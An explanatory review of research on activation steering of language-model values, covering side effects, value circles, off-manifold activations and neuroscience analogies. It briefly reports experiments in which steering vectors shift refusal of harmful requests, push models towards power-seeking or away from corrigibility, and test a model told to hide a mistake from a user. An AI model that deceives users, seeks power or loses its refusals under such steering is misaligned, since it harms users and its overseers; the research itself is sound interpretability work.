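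Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured such a table in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. It covered 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, concision and refusal, in two Gemma 3 models and one Qwen2.5 model. About 50 vectors in each model reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. For each vector, the researchers chose five doses at which the text stayed intact and generated four answers per dose to each of 96 prompts. Another model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

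Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or 22 to 33 per vector. The typical one changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. In the smaller Gemma model, a vector for showing initiative affected 36 other behaviours, which an experimenter measuring only initiative would have missed.

A single pattern, running from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the table of side effects, so vectors with quite different names often had similar effects. Length explained at most 19% of the links between behaviours, so it was not solely responsible for these similarities. About half of the significant links barely changed when Ong and colleagues removed the main pattern.

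The angles between vectors poorly predicted their side effects. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. One reason is that two vectors have the same cosine similarity in either order, but their effects on each other can differ. In the smaller Gemma, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were significant.

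Even a perfectly linear model can behave this way, because the direction that an experimenter adds differs from the direction to which a readout responds. Call these v and r, and suppose two behaviours A and B have

v_A = (1, 0), r_A = (1, −0.5)

v_B = (0, 1), r_B = (0.5, 1)

Adding one unit of steering vector v_A raises behaviour A by 1 and also raises behaviour B by 0.5 (r_B·v_A = 0.5). Adding one unit of v_B raises B by 1 but lowers A by 0.5 (r_A·v_B = −0.5). The two vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine of zero would wrongly suggest that neither has side effects on the other's behaviour.

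Any test of values should also measure refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that some vectors for other behaviours also make models more or less likely to refuse harmful requests, and that this side effect roughly reverses when the dose changes sign. In the models that Ong and colleagues tested, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal, so experimenters have to measure that effect directly.

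An experimenter can also keep one readout and dose several meaningful directions, which is a stricter control than dosing a matched random direction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) makes this comparison for vectors that cause a model to perform a simple word task. In a Llama model, the correct task's vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, while four comparison directions of equal length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the correct vector had an effect of 0.54, but vectors from three structured comparisons had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. A random direction had an effect of only 0.18, so a test against random directions alone would have made the Qwen result look specific to the correct vector.

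*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) applies the same control to a vector for valence, meaning how good or bad something is. The comparison vectors contrast indoor with outdoor, large with small, and fast with slow. In the five models where valence affected choices, the valence vector produced the clearest signed dose response. Some comparison vectors moved choices the same way at both signs. This even effect suggests that the models tended to avoid whichever option was steered.

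### What a circle of values predicts

A list of unrelated readouts can show that a vector has side effects, but not which side effects a true value direction ought to have. Schwartz's theory fills this gap, because it arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values serve similar motives, and opposite values conflict. In a version with 20 values, each is 18 degrees from the next, and the predicted similarity between two values that are k steps apart is

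T = cos(18° × k)

For achievement, this gives the following predictions:

| Other value | Steps from achievement | Predicted similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Power over other people | 1 | 0.95 |
| Stability in society | 5 | 0 |
| Being dependable to one's own group | 10 | −1 |

A positive dose of an achievement vector should therefore make the model value power more and dependability less, without changing how much it values social stability. A negative dose should do the reverse. A vector that only made the model more agreeable would fail the test because it would make the model value all three more.

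*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) compared this circle with the vectors that seven steering methods produce. The researchers assembled about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expressed a value and one intended to be neutral. Most of the questions came from a collection of arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values. The researchers turned each argument's conclusion into a question, used the supporting premise as the answer that expressed the value, and had a language model write the other. For each value, they sampled 200 pairs of answers and extracted a direction at the layer that best separated the two kinds.

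The second answers were not quite neutral, because the model was instructed to dispute the argument, for example by citing costs or counterexamples. All 20 directions may therefore share a component for agreement, or for human rather than machine writing. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of the 20 directions from each one, which removes any component they share equally. They then measured the cosine between every pair of directions and correlated these cosines with the circle's predictions.

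On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, before any instruction tuning, the results were:

| How the method finds its direction | Gain in accuracy on the steered value (percentage points) | Rank correlation with the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference between activations | 11.7 | 0.46 |
| Difference among sparse autoencoder features | 10.0 | 0.51 |
| Rotation towards the value | 9.4 | 0.40 |
| Many small steps through activation space | 9.7 | 0.27 |
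| Training a vector to produce the right answers | 9.6 | 0.11 |
| Training a vector on preferred and rejected answers | 8.9 | 0.12 |
| Estimating the effect of one training step | 5.5 | 0.03 |

Accuracy here means how often the model picked the answer that expressed the value. The vector trained to produce the right answers was about as accurate as the three methods above it. But its relation to the circle was too weak to distinguish from chance, and weaker than the 0.22 for the model's ordinary activations. Training a vector on outputs rewards any direction that produces the right answer, whether or not the model uses that direction to represent the value.

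Larger models fitted the circle better. With the mean-difference method, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.46 between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models tested, and from 0.13 to 0.41 in Gemma 3. Instruction tuning lowered the correlation on Qwen3.5-9B from 0.46 to 0.24. Comparisons between model families are less reliable, because the paper reports two different correlations for the same method on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.37 in one comparison and 0.50 in another.

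Even the best fit was loose, because a correlation of 0.5 means that the circle accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the cosines. The very small p-values also exaggerate the certainty, because they were calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, but they all come from the same 20 vectors.

### Do opposite values really fall?

The cosines don't measure how the vectors affect a model, so Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value in turn and measured the change in accuracy on the other 19, giving 380 side effects for each method. With the four methods that start from differences between activations, values near the steered one gained more accuracy than distant ones. With the three methods trained on outputs, this pattern was weak on Qwen and reversed on Llama.

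They say the better methods raise compatible values and lower opposing ones. But before comparing the effects, they subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average change. Suppose a vector raises compatible values by 9 points, unrelated values by 6 and opposing values by 3. After subtracting the average of 6, these become +3, 0 and −3, so the opposing values appear to fall even though they rose.

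The subtraction makes sense for testing whether the circle predicts the order of the effects. But it also removes the evidence of a broad effect such as agreement, so the original changes need reporting as well. The transfer test steered only towards values. Negative doses would add a useful check, because the circle predicts that subtracting the achievement vector should raise dependability.

Evidence from work on moral foundations theory, which divides morality into concerns such as care and loyalty, supports the same conclusion. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering 14 models along a direction taken from that theory and then giving them Schwartz's questionnaire. Six scores were expected to move in particular directions, with benevolence rising and conformity falling, for instance. They moved as expected in 76% of the 84 combinations of model and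 score, compared with 50% by chance. The scores overlap, so these are fewer than 84 independent tests, but a vector that raised every score would have matched only half of the expected directions.

### One axis behind many conflicts

When a request sets two values against each other, an experimenter can measure both from the same answer. Che and Wu (2026) wrote such requests in *Constitutional Value Potentials*. In one, a user wants to knock down a wasps' nest at home that night, which sets helpfulness against harmlessness. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each value. The outcome is the difference between the two scores, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

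Che and Wu asked whether one set of numbers could describe all of these conflicts. They gave each value i a loading λ_i, and predicted the direction for a conflict between values i and j from the difference in their loadings:

w_ij = Aᵀ(λ_i − λ_j)

The rows of A are directions that all the conflicts share. The main version has only one row, so A is a single axis and each loading is a single number. Suppose privacy has a loading of 1.0, honesty 0.4 and helpfulness −1.4. The differences are 2.4 for privacy over helpfulness, 1.8 for honesty over helpfulness and 0.6 for privacy over honesty. An experimenter can therefore predict a direction for privacy against honesty without any examples of that conflict. Che and Wu call such directions "composed".

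They steered Qwen2.5-7B at layer 12 by clamping every token's projection onto a direction to f times a typical activation norm, where f is the dose. When they fitted the direction to each conflict's own examples, positive doses moved the average outcome towards the value their written constitution preferred, and negative doses moved it the other way. This also held when they kept only highly coherent answers.

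The curve covers doses in both directions, but it cannot show whether the response is linear. The smallest doses were ±0.30, and the point at zero is the unsteered model rather than a model with its projection clamped to zero. Clamping to equal and opposite values also moves an activation by different distances unless its projection starts at zero. The outcome also had more room to rise than to fall, because its average before steering was about −35, which left 135 points above and 65 below.

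Che and Wu compared directions by their swing, the outcome at +0.30 minus the outcome at −0.30. Over eight conflicts, the average swing was 42.8 points for composed directions, 59.0 for directions fitted to the conflict itself and 3.2 for random ones. Composed directions produced nearly three quarters of the fitted effect without any examples of the conflict, and all eight of their swings had the intended sign.

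But with a single shared axis, every composed direction lies along nearly the same line. Clamping uses a direction of unit length, so the loadings determine only which end of that line counts as positive. The success of the composed directions is therefore evidence that one broad axis moves many trade-offs, not that the model has a separate direction for each value. Che and Wu's other results support this reading. When they steered each conflict with directions fitted to the other nine, 86% of the swings exceeded 10 points in the expected direction.

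The axis seems to run from protecting someone to doing what the user wants. Nine of the ten conflicts in the main set have helpfulness or autonomy on one side, and their directions had cosines of 0.33 to 0.65 with the axis. For conflicts between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy, the cosines were between 0 and 0.32, and predictions from the model's activations were also weaker. Che and Wu's extrapolation from the main set, where only one conflict involved privacy, wrongly placed honesty and fairness above privacy.

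Only one of the steered conflicts was between two protective values, honesty and wellbeing. Even the direction fitted to that conflict produced a swing of only 14.9 points, compared with 85.7 for privacy against autonomy. Whether steering can separate one protective value from another is therefore largely untested.

Refusal could explain part of the effect, since the axis had a cosine of 0.3 to 0.5 with a refusal direction in this model. The axis kept most of its power to predict outcomes after the refusal direction was removed, but steering with what remains might be less effective. A swing of 40 points towards privacy could also mean that answers protected privacy better, or only that they respected autonomy less. The judge scored the two values separately, so plotting both scores against the dose would show which changed.

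### When values go together anyway

People who value achievement tend to value power as well. If a model represents the two values as related, a vector that changes both may be an accurate achievement vector, and its effect on power is part of the encoding. It would then be a mistake to require a value vector to leave every other value unchanged.

This objection is right about neighbouring values, but it cannot explain every side effect. Ong and colleagues found pairs of behaviours where steering the first increased the second, but steering the second decreased the first. A correlation cannot explain these pairs because it is the same in both directions. When they scored answers from unsteered models, the strongest pattern accounted for 9% to 10% of the variance, compared with 64% under steering. The two figures are not fully comparable if the steering table averages away more of the noise,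 but the gap suggests that behaviours are more strongly linked under steering than in ordinary text.

The links between values in a model may also differ from those in people. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two small models answer value questionnaires in about 100 roles while boosting one of 25 sparse autoencoder features at a time. They inferred from the answers which values influence which others, then tested these predictions on new roles and questions. When a feature changed one value in Llama 3 8B, the values linked to that value also changed 74% of the time, compared with 46% for unlinked values. In Gemma 2B the figures were much closer, at 57% and 51%.

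Links that GPT-4o generated from Schwartz's theory predicted spillover worse in both models, and linked values changed less often than unlinked ones. So a vector whose effects don't fit Schwartz's circle of human values may still follow the model's own links. However, Kang and colleagues inferred the model's own links partly from steered answers, using the same features they later tested. Their results show that spillover is repeatable, but they don't show that it matches how the values are related without steering.

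Overlap can also come from the examples used to build a vector. An argument about equality may express care for others too, and the mean difference then includes both. Abootorabi and colleagues drew a new sample that favoured arguments with only one labelled value, which made up about half of it. On Qwen, the mean difference's correlation with the circle fell from 0.46 to 0.32. The correlation for ordinary activations also fell, so the change of sample may explain part of the drop.

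One way to test whether two values can move separately is to subtract the overlap between their directions. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) do this in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. If w lists the desired change in projection along each value's direction, and G contains the cosines between the directions, the amounts to add are G⁻¹w. For example, if two directions have a cosine of 0.8, moving only the first by 1 requires adding 2.78 units of it and subtracting 2.22 units of the second. The projection on the first changes by 2.78 − 0.8 × 2.22 = 1, and the projection on the second by 0.8 × 2.78 − 2.22 = 0. Setting the desired changes to 1 and 0.8 instead gives ordinary steering with the first vector alone, where the 0.8 is spillover onto the second value. The experimenter can therefore compare the results with and without this spillover.

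Pan and colleagues tried this on a small Llama model with four values that arise in discussions of climate change, such as accuracy and social justice. A judge compared steered answers with unsteered ones:

| | Steered answer emphasises the target value more | Steered answer emphasises the other values more, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| Overlap removed | 56.8% | 42.9% |

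The effect on the target value remained after the correction, so the model could emphasise one value without the shared component. The gap between the two columns grew from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points. But ordinary steering had not raised the other values on average, even though the vectors overlapped heavily. The correction pushed those other values below their usual level, perhaps because a short answer that dwells on one value has less room for others. The correction also failed for concern about future generations, where the target figure was only 48.8%. On a larger Llama model, the gap grew only from 1.0 to 3.4 points.

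A fairer standard than zero spillover is the spillover that the model's unsteered answers predict. An experimenter could vary the prompts and the characters that the model plays, and measure how much each readout usually changes when benevolence rises by one point. Suppose steering then raises benevolence by two points:

| Readout | Usual change per point of benevolence | Change expected from a benevolence vector | Change expected from a vector for agreement |
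|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for all people | +0.6 | +1.2 | +2 |
| Power | −0.3 | −0.6 | +2 |
| Agreement with unrelated statements | 0 | 0 | +2 |

Both vectors would raise benevolence by the same amount and could produce identical benevolence curves, but the other three readouts distinguish them. A negative dose that lowers benevolence by two points should reverse the sign of every expected change.

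## How do unnatural activations distort the curve?

Steering can link behaviours more tightly than ordinary text does, perhaps because it puts a model into states that text never produces. Many of the 5,376 entries in Gemma-3-27B's residual stream rise and fall together, so researchers often assume that ordinary activations lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions. Activations far from this surface are "off-manifold". The later layers were not trained on such activations, so their response may reveal little about how the model normally works.

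The surface may also be curved, in which case a straight push can follow it only for a short distance. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the activations for the days of the week formed a circle.

Suppose a model's activations lie on a circle of radius 1, with disapproval at (1, 0) and approval at (0, 1). The mean difference between them is (−1, 1). Adding it to the disapproving activation has these effects:

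| Dose | Activation | Distance from the circle |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (2, −1) | 1.24 |
| −0.5 | (1.5, −0.5) | 0.58 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| +0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.29 |
| +1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| +2 | (−1, 2) | 1.24 |

A dose of +1 returns the activation to the circle, while a dose of −1 moves it far outside. An experimenter who started from disapproving prompts might find that subtraction damages the text more than addition does, and would find the reverse with approving prompts. Unequal effects of opposite doses can therefore depend on where the activation starts.

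### Natural and unnatural patterns in the brain

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they stimulate the brain. A few variables can often summarise the activity of a hundred neurons, because the neurons' firing is correlated. Shenoy and Kao (2021), in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, distinguish between "within-manifold" perturbations, which move activity along its natural patterns, and "outside-manifold" ones, which create activity that the circuit would not naturally show. Electrical or light stimulation is generally outside-manifold unless the experimenter designs it around the natural patterns, which usually requires exciting and inhibiting individual neurons with millisecond precision.

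A within-manifold perturbation is a better test of how a circuit's ordinary states affect behaviour, though an outside-manifold perturbation can still show how the circuit responds in dimensions that its ordinary activity doesn't reach. Experimenters can also disturb neural activity by changing the task, for example by moving a target while an animal is reaching for it. The equivalent for a language model is to change the prompt.

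An experimenter can set every entry of a language model's activation exactly, but it is hard to know which combinations of entries are natural.

### A formula for the damage

Xu and colleagues built their formula for preference around this idea. They calculate preference and utility from P₊ and P₋, the probabilities that the model gives to two complete answers with opposite leanings:

preference log-odds = log(P₊/P₋)

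utility log-odds = log[(P₊ + P₋)/(1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Suppose steering changes P₊ from 0.03 to 0.009 and P₋ from 0.01 to 0.001. The preference log-odds rise from 1.1 to 2.2, and the utility log-odds fall from −3.2 to −4.6.

Utility is meant to measure whether the model can still give a coherent, relevant answer, but the formula counts only two particular answers. If steering made the model write an equally good restaurant review in different words, its measured utility would fall.

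Their explanation of the curves rests on two assumptions. One is that training concentrates activations near a low-dimensional set. The other is that the later layers process an activation less reliably the further it lies from that set. They call this reliability "validity" and give its average at dose α as

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here α₀ is a dose at which the steered activation meets the set, L controls how soon validity starts to fall, and p controls how steeply. Utility depends only on D, while preference also depends on the push along the concept's direction, which D multiplies.

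The value of p determines the shape of the preference curve. Suppose each unit of dose would add 1.5 to the log-odds if validity never fell, L is 16, and the other constants are zero:

| Dose | Log-odds without decay | Log-odds with p = ½ | Log-odds with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.68 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 4.24 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 12.0 | 5.37 | 2.40 |
| 16 | 24.0 | 5.82 | 1.41 |

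The log-odds level off when p is ½, and rise and then fall when p is 1. Normalisation produces a curve of exactly the same form as the levelling one, δ/√(1 + δ²) with δ = α/√L, so a good fit to the levelling curve doesn't show that the activations have left the manifold.

For steering vectors, the validity factor fitted utility as closely as preference, explaining at least 97% of the variance. Xu and colleagues also report fits on test questions, but they refitted the constants for those questions rather than predicting the new curves. Most of these fits were also good, but in one case, where they changed a model's weights instead of adding a vector, the formula explained only 70% of the variance in preference.

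A close fit doesn't imply that a vector is useful. The formula explained 97% of the variance for a mean-difference vector on a psychopathy questionnaire, but in a separate comparison, that kind of vector raised Gemma's accuracy on the task only from 50% to 53%.

The paper does not measure distance from the manifold, which is supposed to cause the decay. A more direct test would measure how far each steered activation lies from its nearest neighbours among ordinary activations, then check whether that distance predicts the damage better than the dose does. In some of the results, utility rose slightly at small doses, which the paper interprets as a sign that the unsteered activation was not exactly on the manifold.

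### Changing the angle and the length

Adding a vector usually changes both the direction of an activation and its length. Opposite doses can change the length by different amounts. Suppose an activation has length 1 and a projection of 0.5 on the value direction. Adding 0.5 along that direction lengthens the activation to 1.32, while subtracting 0.5 shortens it to 0.87.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* separates changes in an activation's direction from changes in its length, in experiments on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the methods it compares add a vector, while others rotate the activation towards the vector without changing its length. In the middle layers of the Llama and Qwen models, the lengths of ordinary activations typically had a standard deviation of 10% to 15% of their mean, and in Gemma they varied even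 more. Ordinary activations therefore don't lie on a sphere, which would have made rotation the natural choice.

In the most controlled comparison, addition and rotation brought every token to the same angle with the concept vector, so the steered activations differed only in length. Rotation was better at producing the concept when the push was small, but it did more damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text and to its MMLU scores, especially when the push was large. Shrinking activations back to their original length after ordinary addition also made the text worse. When the steered activations had a cosine of 0.7 with the concept vector, making them 20% longer than the originals gave the best text predictions in every split of the data.

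The proposed explanation is that a longer activation can represent both the concept and the rest of the context more strongly. This is plausible geometrically. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is perpendicular to the concept vector. Adding enough of the concept vector to bring the cosine between them to 0.7 keeps all of the original content and increases the length to 1.40. Rotating the activation to the same cosine keeps its length at 1 but shrinks the original content to 0.71, so whatever the later layers add can outweigh that content more easily.

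Keeping an activation's length constant doesn't guarantee that it is natural. Reporting the angle and length at each dose would show whether opposite doses were equal in size.

### Does the best direction vary?

On a curved surface, the direction from one value to its opposite depends on the starting point. To look for curvature, Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress activations into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. They took 500 pairs of activations for each of four concepts, including power-seeking and corrigibility. For each pair, they divided the length of the shortest path along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the two compressed activations.

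The ratio often differed from 1, and its distribution varied between concepts. The paper treats this as evidence against a flat space, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the compressed numbers have their own scale. If the network shrank all distances to a third, a flat surface would give a ratio of 3. If it shrank some directions more than others, the ratio would also vary between pairs.

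Their steering method works in a space built from polynomial combinations of an activation's entries. It takes a straight step there and converts the result back, which produces a curved path in the original space. They compared this with ordinary addition on two small models. For multiple-choice questions, the largest increases in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points, were:

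| Behaviour | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |

The curved path did better in seven of these eight comparisons. A judge model also scored open-ended answers for humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness. On those, the curved path did better in three comparisons, did worse in four and tied in one. Steering Llama towards rudeness raised the score by 86 points along a straight path but only 26 along a curved one.

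The large differences on Phi may be partly due to the doses. Steps of the same size in the polynomial space and the original space are not equivalent, so the straight pushes may have been too small. Straight pushes raised Phi's scores for the four open-ended traits by 61 to 90 points, so Phi can respond to them.

Raval and colleagues also sorted Llama's activations for one side of the corrigibility data into clusters, then built a vector from each cluster to the matching answers on the other side. These vectors pointed well away from the overall one, but clustering can cause some of that difference. Suppose a cluster lies 2 units to the left of its side's average, and the matching answers lie only 1 unit to the left of theirs. The cluster's vector then includes an extra 1 unit to the right, even if corrigibility has the same direction everywhere. Grouping the prompts by topic instead of by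 their activations would reduce this problem.

The best direction can vary between prompts even without curvature. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the assumption that each concept has a straight direction but allow the directions to overlap. Some overlap is inevitable if a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions.

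For each prompt, subtracting the model's ordinary activation from its activation when the prompt also asks for the concept gives the axis of an imaginary cylinder. A steering vector built from many prompts has one part along this axis and one perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part can point towards a "sensitive sector" of the cylinder, where it helps to produce the concept, or towards a sector where it strengthens competing concepts. In one example, moving along the same axis made the target text steadily more likely with one perpendicular part and less likely with another.

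In tests of the theory on 100 concepts in a two-billion-parameter Gemma and a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, shrinking the perpendicular part of the vector raised both the dose at which the concept appeared and the dose at which the text broke down. When a vector works at a low dose, the effect may therefore come from its perpendicular part, which also makes the text break down at a lower dose.

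Gao and colleagues also checked whether prompts with similar axes responded to steering at similar doses. In Gemma, the correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. They argue that different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis, so one can't tell from the axis which sectors are sensitive. Noise could also explain the result, because the dose at which a judge first detects a concept may vary between runs. Steering each prompt several times would show how much of the variation is stable.

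### Steering only some tokens

Uniform addition pushes even tokens that already express a value strongly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two methods that adjust the dose for each token. Both change a token only if its projection onto the value direction is below a threshold, taken from a classifier trained to separate good answers from bad ones. The target method moves every token below the threshold to the same level. The mirror method reflects each one across the threshold, so tokens further below it move further.

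Suppose the threshold is 5, the target is 9, and three tokens have projections of 2, 4 and 7. Adding 4 gives 6, 8 and 11. The target method gives 9, 9 and 7, and the mirror method gives 8, 6 and 7.

They gave Llama-3.3-70B instructions to hide a mistake from a user or to dismiss a distressed user's feelings, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. Without the harmful instructions, the model scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion. With them, and with each method at its best setting, the results were:

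| Method | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU accuracy | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 94 | 82% | 25 | 88 | 82% |
| Uniform addition | 75 | 89 | about 69% | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 66% | 75 | 91 | 78% |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 79% | 71 | 95 | 82% |

The mirror method did the least damage but also had the smallest effect on both values. Under honesty steering, uniform addition lowered MMLU accuracy by about 13 percentage points but the coherence score by only 5. Readable text is therefore poor evidence that steering has left the rest of the model's processing intact.

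When steering for honesty, the target method did even more damage than uniform addition. Its threshold separates honest answers from dishonest ones, but most exam questions have nothing to do with honesty. In Llama, activations for such neutral text lay near or below the threshold, so the method needlessly pushed many of them towards the honest target. This did not happen with compassion, or with honesty on a Qwen model.

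The adjustments are also less gentle than the description suggests. For honesty, the best target was 36 standard deviations above the mean for honest answers. That figure overstates how extreme the target was, because Herbster and colleagues calculated the standard deviation from averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens do. The best setting for the mirror method took each token below the threshold and moved it to a point seven times as far above. Still, both methods moved the average projection only about a third as far as uniform addition did.

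These per-token methods don't produce a symmetric dose-response curve, because they push in only one direction and give each token a different dose. They are still a useful comparison. If one of them changes a model's choices as much as uniform addition does while causing less damage, the damage probably isn't causing the change.

### Does the model normally use what steering changes?

A vector could have a large effect without damaging the model and still have little to do with how the model usually chooses. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) tested this using a question with no right answer. When asked for a number between 1 and 30, Qwen3-4B strongly favours 17.

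They found a single neuron with a large influence on this preference. When they set it to zero and asked the model for a number between 1 and 40, the share of answers that were 17 rose from 2% to 77%. Setting similar neurons to zero in two related models raised the share from 0% to 69% and from 15% to 95%.

Opposite doses also had opposite effects. Raising and lowering the neuron's activation on 18 prompts moved the odds of 17 against 23 in the predicted direction in 34 of 36 trials, and the other two changes were too small to count. A control neuron, with doses matched for their effect on the residual stream, moved the odds the same way in 20 of 36 trials, but its average effect was only about a tenth as large. The direction of the change alone would have been weak evidence that the chosen neuron was special.

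Huang and Liu then replaced the neuron's activation with values that occur naturally. They recorded it just before the answer under one instruction, such as a request to choose every number with equal probability, and inserted it into a run with an ordinary request. If the neuron carries the difference between the two instructions, this swap should move the answers towards those from the other run. They measured the movement as

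F = 1 − (difference from the other run after the swap)/(difference before the swap)

The difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, summed over all pairs of runs. F is 1 if the swap exactly reproduces the other run's answers, 0 if it leaves the difference unchanged, and negative if it increases the difference.

In the three models, F was 0.009, 0.017 and 0.001. Setting the neuron to zero could control the choice, but the neuron's natural variation carried almost none of the difference between the instructions, even though the instructions shifted about two thirds of the probability to different numbers.

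In another test, they swapped either the neuron or the entire residual-stream vector at the same layer, using the same pairs of prompts:

| What they swapped | F in Qwen3-4B | F in Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron alone | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| The whole residual-stream vector | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Much of the information that distinguishes the instructions therefore passes through this layer, but the neuron alone doesn't carry it. It may contribute in combination with others. Some swaps also had large effects that aren't visible in the averages. In the first test, between 7% and 13% of the swaps moved more than a tenth of the probability, some towards the other run's answers and some away from them.

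The same test would work for Gemma's preference direction. The experimenter could tell Gemma in one run that it loves cheese and in another that it hates cheese, then set the first run's projection onto the preference direction to its value at the same point in the second run. If this changes Gemma's choices about as much as swapping the whole activation does, the direction carries that preference. If it has little effect, the swing from 1% to 99% under steering shows that the later layers can respond to the direction, but not that they normally do.

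### Four checks and their limits

Experimenters can use the following checks to judge whether a dose-response curve reflects natural activations. None of them is enough alone:

| Check | What it helps to rule out | What it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Keep doses within the natural range of projections | An effect that needs an extreme level along the value direction | An unnatural combination of that level with the rest of the activation |
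| Swap in projections from other prompts | An effect that appears only at artificial levels | An unnatural combination, or a preference that the model carries in several directions or at other tokens |
| Repeat the test without changing the activation's length | An effect of length alone | An unnatural direction, or damage from shrinking the rest of the activation |
| Add random vectors of the same length | An effect that any push of that size would have | A side effect specific to the value direction |

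Two properties can each be common but rarely occur together. Many adults are 190 centimetres tall and many weigh 50 kilograms, but very few people that tall weigh so little. Similarly, a projection may be common across all prompts but never occur with the particular prompt that the experimenter is steering.

A dose within the natural range can still change an answer. Huang and Liu changed one answer from 17 to 15 with a dose equal to a quarter of the typical difference in the neuron's activation between prompts. They had selected that prompt because its answer changed, and 17 and 15 were almost tied before steering. On most of the other prompts, 17 was so far ahead that the same dose could not have changed the answer.

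Random vectors are also imperfect controls. Most of a random vector lies in directions along which ordinary activations hardly vary, so the later layers may barely respond to it or may process it badly. This is less of a problem for vectors that represent a contrast unrelated to the property being tested, such as the indoor-outdoor vector used as a control for valence.

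## How can compensation hide or change an effect?

When an experimenter manipulates one part of a brain or a language model, other parts may offset the change. The measured effect then reflects both the manipulation and this compensation. Neuroscientists can look for compensation by comparing sudden silencing of a brain area with permanent damage to it.

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues made this comparison in rats and zebra finches in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015). The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. The researchers injected five of them with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. They injected it into the part of the motor cortex that controls the forepaw, and the rats could then rarely do the task. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*,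 the researchers then accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex and decided to destroy that part completely. Ten days later, with no practice in between, the rat pressed the lever correctly.

The finches gave a similar result. Each male learns a courtship song, and a brain area called HVC controls its timing. Another area, Nif, sends signals to HVC. When Otchy and colleagues silenced Nif in five birds, the birds' songs became as unstructured as a young bird's babbling. When the researchers destroyed Nif in five birds, the songs were close to normal when the birds next sang, two days later.

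To find out what happened during those two days, they recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif, activity in HVC dropped immediately and some of the first songs were garbled. HVC's resting activity recovered within hours, and the song recovered by the second day, most likely because neurons in HVC became more excitable, which made up for the lost input.

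HVC can therefore produce the song without Nif, but not when Nif's input suddenly stops. Otchy and colleagues call an area like Nif "permissive", because the behaviour needs its activity in the short term but doesn't get essential information from it, as it would from an "instructive" area. An experimenter who only silenced Nif might wrongly conclude that it stores part of the song.

### Recovery that hides a normal role

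Conversely, a recovery doesn't show that the silenced area never mattered. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, trained 13 mice to detect faint visual patterns. Silencing the primary visual cortex on a third of trials made the mice much worse at this. The researchers then silenced it throughout every session for six days, and from the first day the mice did about as well as they had without silencing.

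This looks like the finches' recovery, but the deficit returned when Quintana and colleagues went back to silencing the area on a third of trials. If other areas had permanently adjusted to working without the visual cortex, occasional silencing should no longer have caused a deficit. If the adjustment had worn off between sessions, the mice should have started each day of continuous silencing badly, and they didn't. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally rely on the visual cortex and switch to other areas when it is unavailable for long.

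Two brain areas can also compensate for each other's loss. *Methods matter*, a review of such techniques, describes two areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Animals soon recover from losing either one, but not from losing both. Testing each area alone would therefore suggest that neither is necessary.

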